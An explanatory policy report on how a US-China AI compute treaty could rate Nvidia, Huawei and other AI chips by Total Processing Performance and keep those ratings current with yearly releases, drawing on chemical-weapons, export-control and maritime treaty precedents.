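# Keeping treaty ratings of AI chips in step with yearly chip releases

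## What a chip rating is and why a treaty would need one

A chip rating is a number for how much computing power one type of AI chip provides. An international agreement limiting the computing power used for AI would need these ratings because data centers hold many types of chip, and the fastest do many times the work of the slowest. Nvidia and Huawei, the leading American and Chinese designers, now both follow a yearly release cycle, so someone would have to rate new chips every year.

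No treaty of this kind exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent did not report any joint limit on chips or computing power. As of early December, the two presidents were next due to meet in the middle of the month, at the G20 summit in Miami.

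Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that seven would keep a registry of where AI chips are. A registry gives the number of chips, but converting that number into an amount of computing power requires a rating. The most useful worked example is in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

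### Accelerators, operations and precision

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The most important examples for this report are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original use in video games) and Huawei's Ascend chips. Nearly all of that arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. An accelerator does many thousands of these steps at once, far more than an ordinary processor.

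A chip's speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation. Modern AI chips perform hundreds or thousands of trillions of these per second, so their makers quote speeds in teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s), or trillions per second. FLOP without the "per second" measures an amount of work, such as the total arithmetic used to train a model.

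A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. The FP16 format uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter numbers are less exact, but they take less work to multiply and move, and a chip designed for them typically doubles its speed each time the length halves. The Nvidia H100, for example, runs at 989 TFLOP/s in FP16 and at about twice that in FP8. Both figures are correct, so a treaty that didn't specify the precision would let each party quote whichever figure suited it.

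### Why a limit needs a common unit

Countries buy different AI chips, so a treaty that limited only the number of chips could allow them very different amounts of computing power. The purchases of the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement would matter most, are becoming less alike. Bessent told reporters in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that US licenses allow them, while China tries to build its own range. Under a limit of one million chips each, one country could have a million Nvidia chips and the other a million Ascends, and their total computing power could differ by a factor of two or more. The limit would also reward whichever country packed the most computing power into each chip.

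Naval negotiators had a similar problem in 1922. Scher and colleagues cite that year's Washington Naval Treaty as precedent for numerical caps because it limited warships by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. A ship's displacement changes with its load, so the drafters had to define a "standard displacement" that left out fuel to make the tonnage of different navies comparable.

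The obvious way to rate a chip is by its speed, in operations per second. Scher and colleagues choose this measure because they think it matters more than a chip's other properties, though they concede that those properties, especially memory, also affect training.

### The formula: total processing performance

The measure they use is Total Processing Performance (TPP), which comes from US export controls on chips. It multiplies speed by bit length:

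TPP = 2 × (non-sparse MacTOPS) × (bit length of the multiply input)

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step contains two operations, so the first part of the formula doubles MacTOPS to get the chip's speed in TFLOP/s. "Non-sparse" excludes the higher speeds that chipmakers often advertise by assuming that many of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. The H100 does 494.5 trillion steps per second in FP16, or 989 TFLOP/s, and multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of 15,824.

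Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length removes most of the difference between precisions. Halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed, so the product, TPP, hardly changes, and an H100 scores about 15,800 in either FP16 or FP8. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as the capacity of one H100, which they set at 989 TFLOP/s in FP16 or a TPP of 15,824.

That "or" makes no difference for the H100, but it would for some other chips. A chip designed mainly for FP8 might manage 500 TFLOP/s in FP16 and 1,500 in FP8. It would rate as 0.51 of an H100 by its FP16 speed and 0.76 by its TPP in FP8. The definition leaves the choice of precision open. The American export rules use the highest result, which is the sensible reading because an owner can always run the chip in whatever format it handles best.

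### Huawei's chips in Nvidia's unit

The top version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT reaches 547 TFLOP/s in FP16, 1,034 in FP8 and 2,007 in FP4. Multiplying each speed by the number format's bit length gives 8,752, 8,272 and 8,028. The chip's rating is the highest of the three, 8,752, or 0.55 H100-equivalents.

Its predecessor, the Ascend 910C, has a TPP of roughly 12,500, or 0.79 H100-equivalents. This is based on Huawei's figure of up to 300,000 TFLOP/s for a system of 384 chips, which is about 781 TFLOP/s per chip in FP16. The newer chip rates about 30% lower.

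Huawei's 950DT improves on the 910C in ways that TPP does not reflect. The 910C has no FP8 mode, so it runs 8-bit floating-point work at its FP16 speed of 781 teraflops. The 950DT runs that work about a third faster, at 1,034 teraflops, and is more than two and a half times as fast as the 910C in FP4. Its memory also delivers 4 terabytes a second, and for many tasks memory speed limits a chip more than arithmetic speed does. If a country replaced every 910C with a 950DT, its official total would fall by 30% even though some of its most common workloads would run faster.

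The table compares the H100 with the 910C and three versions of the 950. All five ratings are based on FP16 speed. The last two columns show how many of each chip it takes to exceed the MIRI draft's size limit for unmonitored clusters, first by computing power and then by memory.

| Chip | FP16 speed (TFLOP/s) | TPP | H100-equivalents | Chips to pass the computing limit | Chips to pass the memory limit |
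|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 1.00 | 17 | 17 |
| Ascend 910C | about 781 | about 12,500 | 0.79 | 21 | 11 |
| Ascend 950DT (36 cores, 144 GB) | 547 | 8,752 | 0.55 | 29 | 9 |
| Ascend 950PR (32 cores, 128 GB) | 486 | 7,776 | 0.49 | 33 | 11 |
| Ascend 950PR (28 cores, 112 GB) | 425 | 6,800 | 0.43 | 38 | 12 |

### Where the rating does its work

Scher and colleagues define a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power (a total TPP of 253,184) or more than the memory of 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). Chips count together if they share a site, if fast links connect them, or if their owner has networked them to work on the same task. Parties would have to move every such cluster into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university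 lab, so the rule would exempt nearly all private owners.

The number 16 makes sense only alongside the draft's limits on training. Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s at full speed in FP16 perform 15,824 TFLOP/s, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. An illegal run on unmonitored chips would therefore be possible but very slow. Real clusters would take longer because they run well below their peak speed. In FP8 the time halves, because the draft counts operations in whatever format the developer uses if that gives the larger total.

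All of this depends on the rating being about right. If a new chip were given half the rating it deserved, its owner could assemble twice the real computing power without passing the computing limit, and could do two years of computing in one.

The memory limit softens the problem somewhat. Scher and colleagues included it to hinder illicit training spread over many small clusters, but the table shows that Huawei's chips also reach it before the computing limit. Nine of the larger-memory 950DTs are enough to exceed the memory limit, while exceeding the computing limit takes 29. Inspectors need only count gigabytes to check it, so they could apply it to a chip that nobody had yet rated. A treaty that capped a country's total computing power would have no such backstop unless its drafters added one.

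Another reason the MIRI draft may be an easier test of ratings than a real treaty is that it restricts research on more powerful or more efficient AI chips, so new types would come slowly, if at all. Under a milder treaty that let chipmakers keep developing new chips, new types would have to be rated for as long as the treaty lasted.

### Formula, benchmark and negotiated ratings

TPP is a formula rating. The parties agree on a rule once, and anyone with a chip's specifications can then work out its number. The calculation takes a minute, but the parties must wait for the specifications and then for somebody to check them, because the figures come from the chipmaker and a treaty partner has no reason to trust them. Huawei has published a technical paper with speeds for several versions of the 950, which is a good start. But checking a peak speed means examining the chip itself, and American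 inspectors could not count on buying one, because Huawei has said that demand at home keeps it from expanding fully into foreign markets.

The specifications also have to be precise. Huawei sells the same piece of silicon, the Ascend 950, in several versions, and their ratings in the table run from 0.43 to 0.55. Huawei's published speeds for the 950PR add together two kinds of core, and the parties would need to agree in advance whether both count. These are small questions, but a lawyer for one side could argue about either for months if the rule did not address it.

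A benchmark rating comes from running agreed workloads on a chip and timing them. It reflects things a formula misses, such as memory speed and software quality, so the two ratings can differ widely. Research by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek put the 910C at about 60% of an H100 when running models, while the formula gives it 79%. Benchmarking takes longer, however, because testers need finished chips and software that works properly on them. Software for a new accelerator can keep improving long after the first sale, so an early test would understate what the chip will later do, while waiting would leave the chip unrated in the meantime.

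Benchmarks have a further weakness when used in a treaty. In the ordinary chip market, every company tunes its software to get the best score it can. Under a limit on computing power, a low score is better for the owner because it lets them hold more chips. A party that supplied the software for its own test would therefore have a strong reason to supply slow software, and it would be hard to prove that it had done so deliberately.

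A negotiated rating takes effect only when the parties, or a council that acts for them, agree to it. It can reflect anything the parties think relevant, including considerations that no formula or test would capture. In principle they could agree on a rating in an afternoon, but the chip's manufacture or delivery sets no deadline for them. A government whose newest chip is awaiting a rating may be in no hurry for that chip to count under the treaty.

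In practice the three overlap, because someone has to negotiate both a formula and the workloads in a benchmark. The speed of rating depends on whether the parties consent once, at the start, or again for each chip. Under the MIRI draft, a new accelerator with known specifications would get its TPP without a vote, but Washington or Beijing could veto a change to the definition of the unit, such as the 910C and 950DT might well prompt.

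## When new chips arrive: the Nvidia and Huawei schedules

A rating is late if the chip is already running when the rating takes effect. Treaty raters would therefore want to know when each new type of chip's specifications become public, so that work on a formula rating can start, and when the first owner switches it on. Nvidia and Huawei usually publish specifications months ahead of sale. The date of first use is often hard to establish, even afterwards.

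### From design to general sale

A large AI chip takes roughly three to four years to go from first plans to first sales, and engineers spend most of that time on design. At tape-out, they send the finished design to a factory, usually TSMC's in Taiwan for Nvidia and SMIC's in mainland China for Huawei. The first working chips come back some months later. Engineers test them and send samples to large customers, and if they find no serious problems, the factory starts mass production. The durations below are rules of thumb, and individual chips differ widely from them.

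| Stage | Typical duration | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Design | two to three years | almost nothing |
| Tape-out to first working chips | three to five months | nothing, unless the company mentions it |
| Samples and testing | six to nine months, more if the chip needs a fix | leaks from customers and suppliers |
| Announcement | one event, up to two years before first shipment or after it | whatever the company publishes |
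| Volume production | builds up over two to four quarters | company accounts, orders for memory |
| First deployment | within weeks of the first shipments | a customer's press release, if there is one |
| General sale | up to several months after first deployment | price lists and cloud catalogues |

Companies overlap these stages, so they can release a new chip every year even though each one takes three years to develop. According to 杨 (2026), in *2026华为全联接大会*, Huawei was still testing systems built on its 950DT in September 2026 when it announced that development of the next generation, the 960 series, was ready ahead of schedule. Huawei had set a release date for the generation after that, the 970, a year earlier, before it had settled some of the chip's specifications.

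Nvidia's reports on Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, show how long the later stages take. The company told investors in August 2025 that the Rubin chips were at the factory, sent customers the first samples in February 2026 and scheduled production shipments for the second half of the year. That is about a year from tape-out to shipment. Huawei gives launch dates but rarely says when a chip has taped out or when samples have gone to customers, so an American official would have much less information about its chips' progress.

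The rating lag runs from a chip's first operational use, so a treaty would have to specify whether using samples counts. Nvidia shipped 13,000 Blackwell samples in the three months to October 2024, before volume production began. A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of 36,000, or about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so those samples came to around 30,000 H100-equivalents. Most presumably went into test racks, but a chip that works well enough to test can usually train a model.

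### Planned and actual dates

The next table compares the dates the two companies first published with what happened or with their latest plans. Nvidia's first dates come from each chip's announcement or an earlier roadmap, and Huawei's come from the roadmap that Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, presented in September 2025.

| Chip | First published date | Actual or latest date | Movement |
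|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | third quarter 2022 | October 2022 | a few weeks late |
| Nvidia Blackwell | volume from about the third quarter of 2024 | volume from November 2024 to January 2025 | about one quarter late |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | second half of 2025 | July 2025 | none |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | second half of 2026 | none |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 | 2027, though its new racks may come in 2028 | none so far for the chip |
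| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | 2028 | none |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | no public date | system launch March 2025 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | first quarter 2026 | March 2026 | none |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | fourth quarter 2026 | large-scale supply at the end of 2026 or early 2027 | up to one quarter late |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | fourth quarter 2027 | first quarter 2027 | three quarters early |
| Huawei Ascend 960PR | fourth quarter 2027 | third quarter 2027 | one quarter early |
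| Huawei Ascend 970 | fourth quarter 2028 | 2028 | none |
| Huawei Ascend 980 | not on the 2025 roadmap | 2029 | new |

Until 2024 Nvidia released a new data center chip design about every two years. It then moved to yearly releases, partly by adding an improved "Ultra" version between full redesigns.

Blackwell is the clearest example of a delay. Nvidia announced it in March 2024, and in May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected shipments to grow through the summer and customers to have data centers running by the end of the year. In August the press reported a design flaw that would delay shipments by three months or more. Nvidia confirmed that it had changed one of the chip's masks, the stencils a factory uses to print circuits, because too few of the manufactured chips worked. Volume shipments began in the company's fiscal fourth quarter, from November to January.

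Outsiders have also reported delays that did not happen. In August 2025 analysts at Fubon, a Taiwanese brokerage, wrote that Nvidia was redesigning Rubin and would probably ship it late. Nvidia denied this, and Rubin stayed within its planned release window. If a treaty body had planned its year around the analysts' note, it would have started work on Rubin too late.

Nvidia's open question is when Rubin Ultra will arrive. Nvidia designed a new rack for the chip, called Kyber, which holds more chips than the present one, and press reports have put the first Kyber racks in 2028 instead of 2027. The chip could still arrive in 2027, since Nvidia could sell it in an older rack design. For a treaty that rates chips, it is safer to assume a 2027 release.

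### Huawei's early arrivals

In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) promised that Huawei would release chips on a one-year cycle and double computing power with each release. Xu scheduled the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026, the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 for the fourth quarter of 2028. The 950PR, which Huawei designed mainly for running models, went on sale on time in March 2026.

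A year later David Wang, another rotating chairman, changed the dates for the later chips. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported that Huawei would launch the 960DT, the version for training, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. The 2025 roadmap had a single date for the whole 960 series. Anyone who had planned from it to rate one chip in late 2027 would now have two to rate, the first nine months sooner. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, added that some of the announced numbers still needed a datasheet to confirm them.

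The 960DT's earlier launch may matter less than it first appears. Huawei sells most of its computing power in supernodes (also called SuperPoDs), large sets of linked chips that work as one machine. In 2025 it planned to sell the supernode built on the 960 from the fourth quarter of 2027. Under the new plan, the air-cooled version goes on sale in the third quarter and the liquid-cooled one in the fourth, according to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026). The chip's launch therefore moved up by three quarters, but the supernode that will hold most of the chips moved up by one at most. Customers might still run 960DTs in smaller servers from the spring, so a rating body would have to be ready by the first quarter anyway.

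Huawei also redesigned the system. The 2025 plan was for up to 15,488 chips and 30 exaFLOP/s in FP8 (an exaFLOP/s is a million teraFLOP/s). The version Wang presented has 4,096 chips and 8 exaFLOP/s. Each chip delivers about 1,950 TFLOP/s in both plans, so its rating would have stayed the same even though the system shrank by almost three quarters. This is a practical reason for a treaty to rate chips rather than systems.

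The people rating chips for a treaty gain time when a chip is delayed and lose it when one arrives early. Nvidia published the H100's speeds about seven months before the first systems shipped, Blackwell's about eight months before volume shipments, and Blackwell Ultra's about four months before the first customer installed it. Huawei gave six months' notice of the 950PR. A chip that arrives nine months early can therefore ship before its specifications would normally have been published, unless the company publishes them early too. Huawei did give the 960's headline speeds in 2025, but a rating body that had scheduled its work for the summer of 2027 would still not be ready.

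Huawei's planned early launch of the 960DT would also overlap with the rollout of its predecessor, the 950DT. Huawei expects large-scale supply of 950DT systems to begin in the same few months, at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If rating a chip took even half a year, both chips would be unrated at the same time.

### When did the 950 enter service?

On September 17, the day of Wang's speech, Huawei gave two different accounts of the 950's progress. Wang announced that 950 supernodes had begun commercial use at scale. Xu told foreign journalists that 950DT supernodes were still in testing and that the supply of the 950PR was not yet very big, according to the company's summary of the session, carried in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). Both statements could be true, because Wang may have meant supernodes built with the 950PR, which Huawei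 had planned from the start to sell in supernode servers as well as on cards. A treaty partner would date the 950 supernodes' first use to September or to around the turn of the year, depending on which statement it relied on.

Wang also said that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes. AsiaOne noted that he gave no breakdown, and other reports disagreed about which systems he meant. According to 董, they were 950 systems. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) identified them as 910C systems, and 杨 gave the figure as a running total for all Ascend supernodes. The running total is the most plausible reading, with 910C systems making up most of it. Huawei had already deployed more than 300 of the 910C systems by September 2025, and a thousand 950 supernodes would be hard to reconcile with Xu's remarks on supply.

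By then some 950s had been running for months. Huawei showed a working machine with 1,024 of them at a Shanghai conference in July. Even at 0.43 H100-equivalents per chip, the lowest rating for the family in the previous section, that machine equals about 440 H100-equivalents, some 27 times the size at which the MIRI draft would require a cluster to be in a monitored facility. Huawei's September summary also mentions a cluster of 256,000 cards that it was "deploying and testing", but doesn't give the number already installed.

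Testing therefore complicates any definition of first use. If a treaty exempted testing, a party could call a very large cluster a test for as long as it liked. If testing counted as first use, companies would have to declare chips they were still debugging, and many would object to showing a rival government an unfinished product. One compromise would exempt a fixed number of chips of each type, perhaps a few hundred, and count every chip above that number from the day it is switched on.

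### How many ratings a year

The roadmaps suggest one new chip per company per year, or two for Huawei from 2026. The number of ratings would be higher because companies sell the same design in several versions. Hopper ended up as at least seven products:

- the H100 in three forms: a module for dedicated AI servers, a plug-in card and a paired card
- the H200, which has more memory, as a module and as a card
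- the H800 and the H20, made for the Chinese market

These Nvidia products came out over about three years but need only four different TPP ratings. The H100, H200 and H800 modules all have a TPP of 15,824, the two newer cards about 13,400, the older plug-in card about 12,100 and the H20 2,368. The H800 has the same rating as the H100 because Nvidia slowed only the links between chips, which TPP doesn't measure.

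A sensible treaty would let a new product inherit the rating of an old one once somebody had confirmed that their speeds were the same. This would remove almost half of Hopper's events.

Nvidia sold its Blackwell design as the B100, the B200 and the GB200, with TPPs of 28,000, 36,000 and 40,000. The TPPs differ because each version has a higher electrical power limit than the last. If an owner could raise the limit on a cheaper version, with better cooling and a software change, its rating would be too low by up to 30%. The parties could rate every version at the highest speed any of them reaches, which would be simpler to police but unfair to buyers of the slower ones.

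The Ascend 950 already needs three ratings, as the previous section's table showed. Somebody would also have to agree which chips in Huawei's broader range need a rating at all. Wang counted 11 chips built around UnifiedBus, the company's technology for linking processors, but they cover storage, networking and system management as well as computing, and most would not need a rating.

AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, now releases new accelerators every year, most recently in July (SiliconANGLE, *AMD debuts next-generation AI infrastructure for frontier models*, 2026). Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers and rent them out. 华尔街见闻's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026) lists six Chinese chipmakers besides Huawei: T-Head (owned by Alibaba), Kunlunxin (Baidu), Cambricon, Hygon, Biren and Moore Threads.

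The table gives a rough estimate of the new ratings needed in an ordinary year, assuming that products with identical speeds share one.

| Maker | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2 | 4 | one main chip plus card, lower-power or export versions |
| Huawei | 2 | 4 | PR and DT chips, in one or two versions each |
| AMD | 2 | 3 | two chips in 2025, three in the series for 2026 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | one chip in 2025, separate training and inference chips in 2026 |
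| Amazon | 1 | 1 | one new Trainium chip about every year |
| Six other Chinese makers | 3 | 6 | a new chip from each every one to two years |
| Total | 11 | 20 | |

That is one new rating every three to five weeks, and the estimate leaves out Microsoft, Meta and smaller firms that also design accelerators. If a formula set the ratings, most of the work, even at 20 ratings a year, would be checking the specifications in a laboratory that both sides accept. Negotiating each rating would be much more burdensome, because the parties would have to start a new negotiation about once a month.

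A rating body could reasonably start with Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. IDC, a market research firm, put shipments of AI accelerator cards in China at about 4 million in 2025, according to 华尔街见闻. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million of them and Huawei 812,000, together about three quarters of the total. T-Head came next with 265,000, while Kunlunxin and Cambricon shipped about 116,000 each. These figures count slow and fast cards equally, but they suggest that a mistake in rating a small maker's chip would do limited harm for a year or two.

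### Chips that ran before anyone announced them

All the notice periods above assume that the maker announces a chip before using it. Google used its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip built to run neural networks in its own data centers, for more than a year before revealing it in May 2016. It published a detailed description in April 2017, so an outside body applying a formula would have had no figures for about two years after the chip went into service in 2015. Google also deployed the chip quickly, running real applications on it in a data center 22 days after testing the first silicon.

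The first TPU had only about 0.05 of an H100's performance by the TPP formula, but the conditions that kept it out of public view are now more common. A company that makes chips for its own use doesn't need a price list, a launch event or customer briefings, so announcement and general sale, the two stages outsiders see best, can come late or never. Google now tends to announce new TPUs months before it rents them out, because it wants cloud customers, but those announcements don't show when its own teams begin using them.

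A more recent example is the Zhenwu 810E, an accelerator from the Chinese company T-Head. State television showed its specifications in September 2025, in a report on a data center in Qinghai province, but T-Head did not present the chip until January 2026. IDC's figure of 265,000 T-Head cards for 2025 may include older models, but a company shipping that many was plainly well past the sample stage. Anyone waiting for the official launch would have started rating the chip months after customers began using it.

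Neither company broke a rule, because none required an announcement. A treaty could require one before a chip's first use, and a government that wanted to comply would find this easy. A government that didn't could hide a chip among those missing from the published roadmaps, which are incomplete. In 2025, after listing the Ascend chips planned for the following three years, Xu said Huawei was also developing others, which he did not name.

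## How long international bodies take to rate or list something new

Nvidia and Huawei have recently published new chips' speeds four to eight months before shipping them. A treaty body would have to rate a chip within that time to have the rating ready on the first day of use. No international body has rated an AI chip, so the nearest evidence comes from bodies that add items to controlled lists or change how they measure them. Three such changes, to the rules on chemical weapons, exported computers and merchant ships, took 20 to 25 months.

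Before an international body can rate or list something new, the item has to be tested or assessed and governments have to agree. There is then a gap between the decision and the date it takes effect, which gives companies and inspectors time to prepare. Each government may then have to write the change into its own law.

### Chemical weapons: the Novichok listing

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must declare and let inspectors check. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference, no votes against it and ratification by every state that voted for it. For the schedules, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV* has a simpler procedure:

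1. A member sends its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who passes it to all the others.
2. The Director-General has 60 days from receiving the proposal to evaluate its consequences.
3. The Executive Council, a smaller group of members, has 90 days from receiving it to recommend adoption or rejection.
4. Every member then has 90 days to object. If nobody does, the Council's recommendation stands.
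5. If anybody objects, the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, decides at its next session.
6. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members of it, unless the Council or the Conference chooses another period.

The Council could act on the day a proposal arrived, but the 90-day period for objections is fixed. With the normal 180 days of notice, the process takes at least 270 days, or about nine months. It takes 360 days if the Director-General and the Council use all the time they are allowed and no member objects. The Council could also recommend a shorter notice period, which would bring the minimum down towards three months.

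Members first changed the schedules after somebody poisoned the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, on March 4, 2018, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. Britain accused Russia, which denied it. The next table gives the dates from the Conference's two decisions, as printed in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) and the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

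| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| October 16, 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose listing two Novichok families | 0 |
| December 14, 2018 | Director-General's evaluation | 59 |
| January 14, 2019 | Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 |
| April 2019 | Russia objects | 167 to 180 |
| November 27, 2019 | Conference adopts the change | 407 |
| December 10, 2019 | Director-General notifies members | 420 |
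| June 7, 2020 | Change takes effect | 600 |

The Director-General finished one day before the deadline, and the Council finished on the last day allowed. Without Russia's objection, the change could have taken effect in October 2019, after 360 days. The objection added 240 days, mostly because the Conference did not meet until late November.

Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain what happened in those months in *Updating the CWC*. Russia had made its own five-part proposal in November 2018. The Council did not recommend it, because members disagreed about whether the chemicals in the fifth part met the criteria for Schedule 1, the strictest list. In April 2019 Russia objected to the Western proposal, then offered at the end of the month to merge the two. The Western sponsors refused and insisted on separate decisions. Russia dropped the fifth part in September, and the Conference adopted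 both proposals by consensus in November.

Two governments rating each other's chips could easily bargain in the same way. Beijing could hold up the rating of a new Nvidia chip, without any technical objection to it, until Washington accepted a lower rating for an Ascend chip, and Washington could do the reverse.

Identifying the agent took up little of the 600 days. OPCW experts had confirmed the identity of the Salisbury poison by April 12, 2018, less than six weeks after the attack, and a former Soviet chemist had published the structures of the Novichoks about ten years earlier. Western governments had known of the agents since the 1990s. Costanzi and Koblentz write that these governments kept the agents out of the original negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon. Even after Salisbury, nobody submitted a proposal for more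 than seven months. A government that learned from its spies that a rival's chip was faster than declared would also have to choose whether to reveal how it knew.

Some of the delay probably had more to do with the dispute over the Salisbury poisonings than with the list itself. UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, asked whether the technical change had solved the Chemical Weapons Convention's problems of compliance and accountability or only hidden them temporarily. An unrelated dispute between the United States and China could similarly delay a chip rating that both countries' engineers accepted.

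During the notice period, the OPCW (2020) issued guidance on what members would have to declare and what its inspectors would visit, and governments changed their own regulations. According to *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), Australia's new rules took effect on June 7, 2020, the same day as the international change. Australian officials had found that nobody in the country had ever made or used the chemicals. According to the Canada Treaty Series, the change took effect for Canada on February 5, 2021, eight months later, although Canada had helped to propose the listing. The convention sets one date for all members, so the gap presumably came from Canadian procedure.

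This delay was less dangerous than a similar one would be for chips. An unlisted nerve agent is still illegal to use, since the convention bans using any chemical's toxicity to harm people, and the schedules only determine what members must declare. A treaty that limits computing power has no equivalent rule, because AI chips are legal and the treaty limits only how many a country has. Even so, the delay may have helped Russia. In April 2018 it announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks were developed. If the demolition was complete by June 2020, Russia never had to declare the site.

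The Novichok listing was the only change made to the schedules under this procedure up to 2020, so it may not be typical. It was unusually urgent because it followed a death in England and the expulsion of more than a hundred diplomats, but it also faced an unusually determined opponent.

### Computers: the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. It is not a treaty, and its lists have no legal force until each member adopts them. Members submit proposals early each year, technical experts discuss them in spring and autumn, and a plenary meeting in Vienna in December adopts those that every member agrees on. Each government then changes its own regulations, with no common deadline.

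The rules set no minimum time, but because of the calendar, a proposal made in March waits about nine months for the plenary. A chip announced in April, after that year's proposals had gone in, could wait twenty months. By then, its maker would probably be selling the successor.

At the plenary of December 6 and 7, 2017, members agreed to raise the computer speed above which exporters need a license from 16 to 29 "weighted" teraFLOP/s. The United States put this into its regulations on October 24, 2018, ten and a half months later. The European Union followed on December 15, just over a year after the plenary. The European Commission had adopted the text in October, but the European Parliament and the member governments then had two months to object. Counting from a proposal in the spring of 2017, the process took about 20 months in the United States and 21 in Europe.

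The change was not controversial, and the members had already agreed on the exact number. Officials only had to copy it into national law, along with the rest of that year's changes, but this took longer than the international negotiation. For seven weeks between October and December, an American company could export a computer without a license when a German company still needed one.

Since the 2017 change relaxed a control, the delay only kept the old, stricter limit in place for longer. For a chip treaty, the effect of a delay would depend on the direction of the change. If a new rating were higher than the number a party had been using, that party could report too little computing power until the new rating took effect.

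After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, consensus became much harder to reach at Wassenaar, where every member, including Russia, has a veto. Several members wanted to control exports of quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster than ordinary computers. Without agreement at Wassenaar, they adopted similar controls on their own. Britain's took effect on April 1, 2024, the United States' on September 6, 2024, and the European Union's in November 2025, more than nineteen months after Britain's.

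Like-minded governments can work around a blocked list this way because each controls its own exports. This would not work in a treaty between rivals. Washington could set its own rating for an Ascend chip, but China would not be bound by it, and the two governments would keep separate counts of the same chips.

### Ships: tacit acceptance

Amendments to the 1960 safety convention of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, needed the express acceptance of two thirds of member governments. The IMO adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none ever took effect, mostly because governments did not get around to accepting them.

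In the 1970s it switched to tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object. In MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, the procedure for changing a technical annex has these steps:

1. The IMO circulates the proposed amendment at least six months before a committee considers it.
2. The committee adopts it by a two-thirds majority of the treaty's parties present and voting.
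3. Governments have a period of at least ten months to object. The amendment fails only if a third of the parties object, or parties whose merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.
4. It takes effect six months after the end of that period.

The minimum is therefore 22 months, far longer than for chemical weapons. Tacit acceptance is reliable but slow. Governments get a long time to object because their silence will bind them.

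The IMO used this procedure for the Energy Efficiency Design Index, which is quite similar to a chip rating. The formula calculates how much carbon dioxide a new ship emits in carrying a ton of cargo one mile, based on its engine power, fuel consumption, capacity and speed. The IMO's environment committee published a trial version in August 2009. The organization circulated the treaty amendment in late November 2010, and the committee adopted it on July 15, 2011, by 49 votes to 5, with China voting against. The period for objections ended on July 1, 2012, and the rule took effect on January 1, 2013, about 25 months after circulation and more than three years after the trial formula.

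China and four other parties opposed the amendment, far fewer than the third of the parties needed to stop it. As a concession, the majority allowed governments to exempt their ships from the requirement for up to four years, so some ships ordered as late as 2016 could avoid it.

Since 2013, nobody has had to negotiate over an individual ship. A surveyor calculates a preliminary number from the design and confirms it at the sea trials, and the committee can update its guidelines on the calculation without another round of tacit acceptance. The 25-month process was needed only once, to adopt the formula. A treaty that rates chips by formula could work in much the same way.

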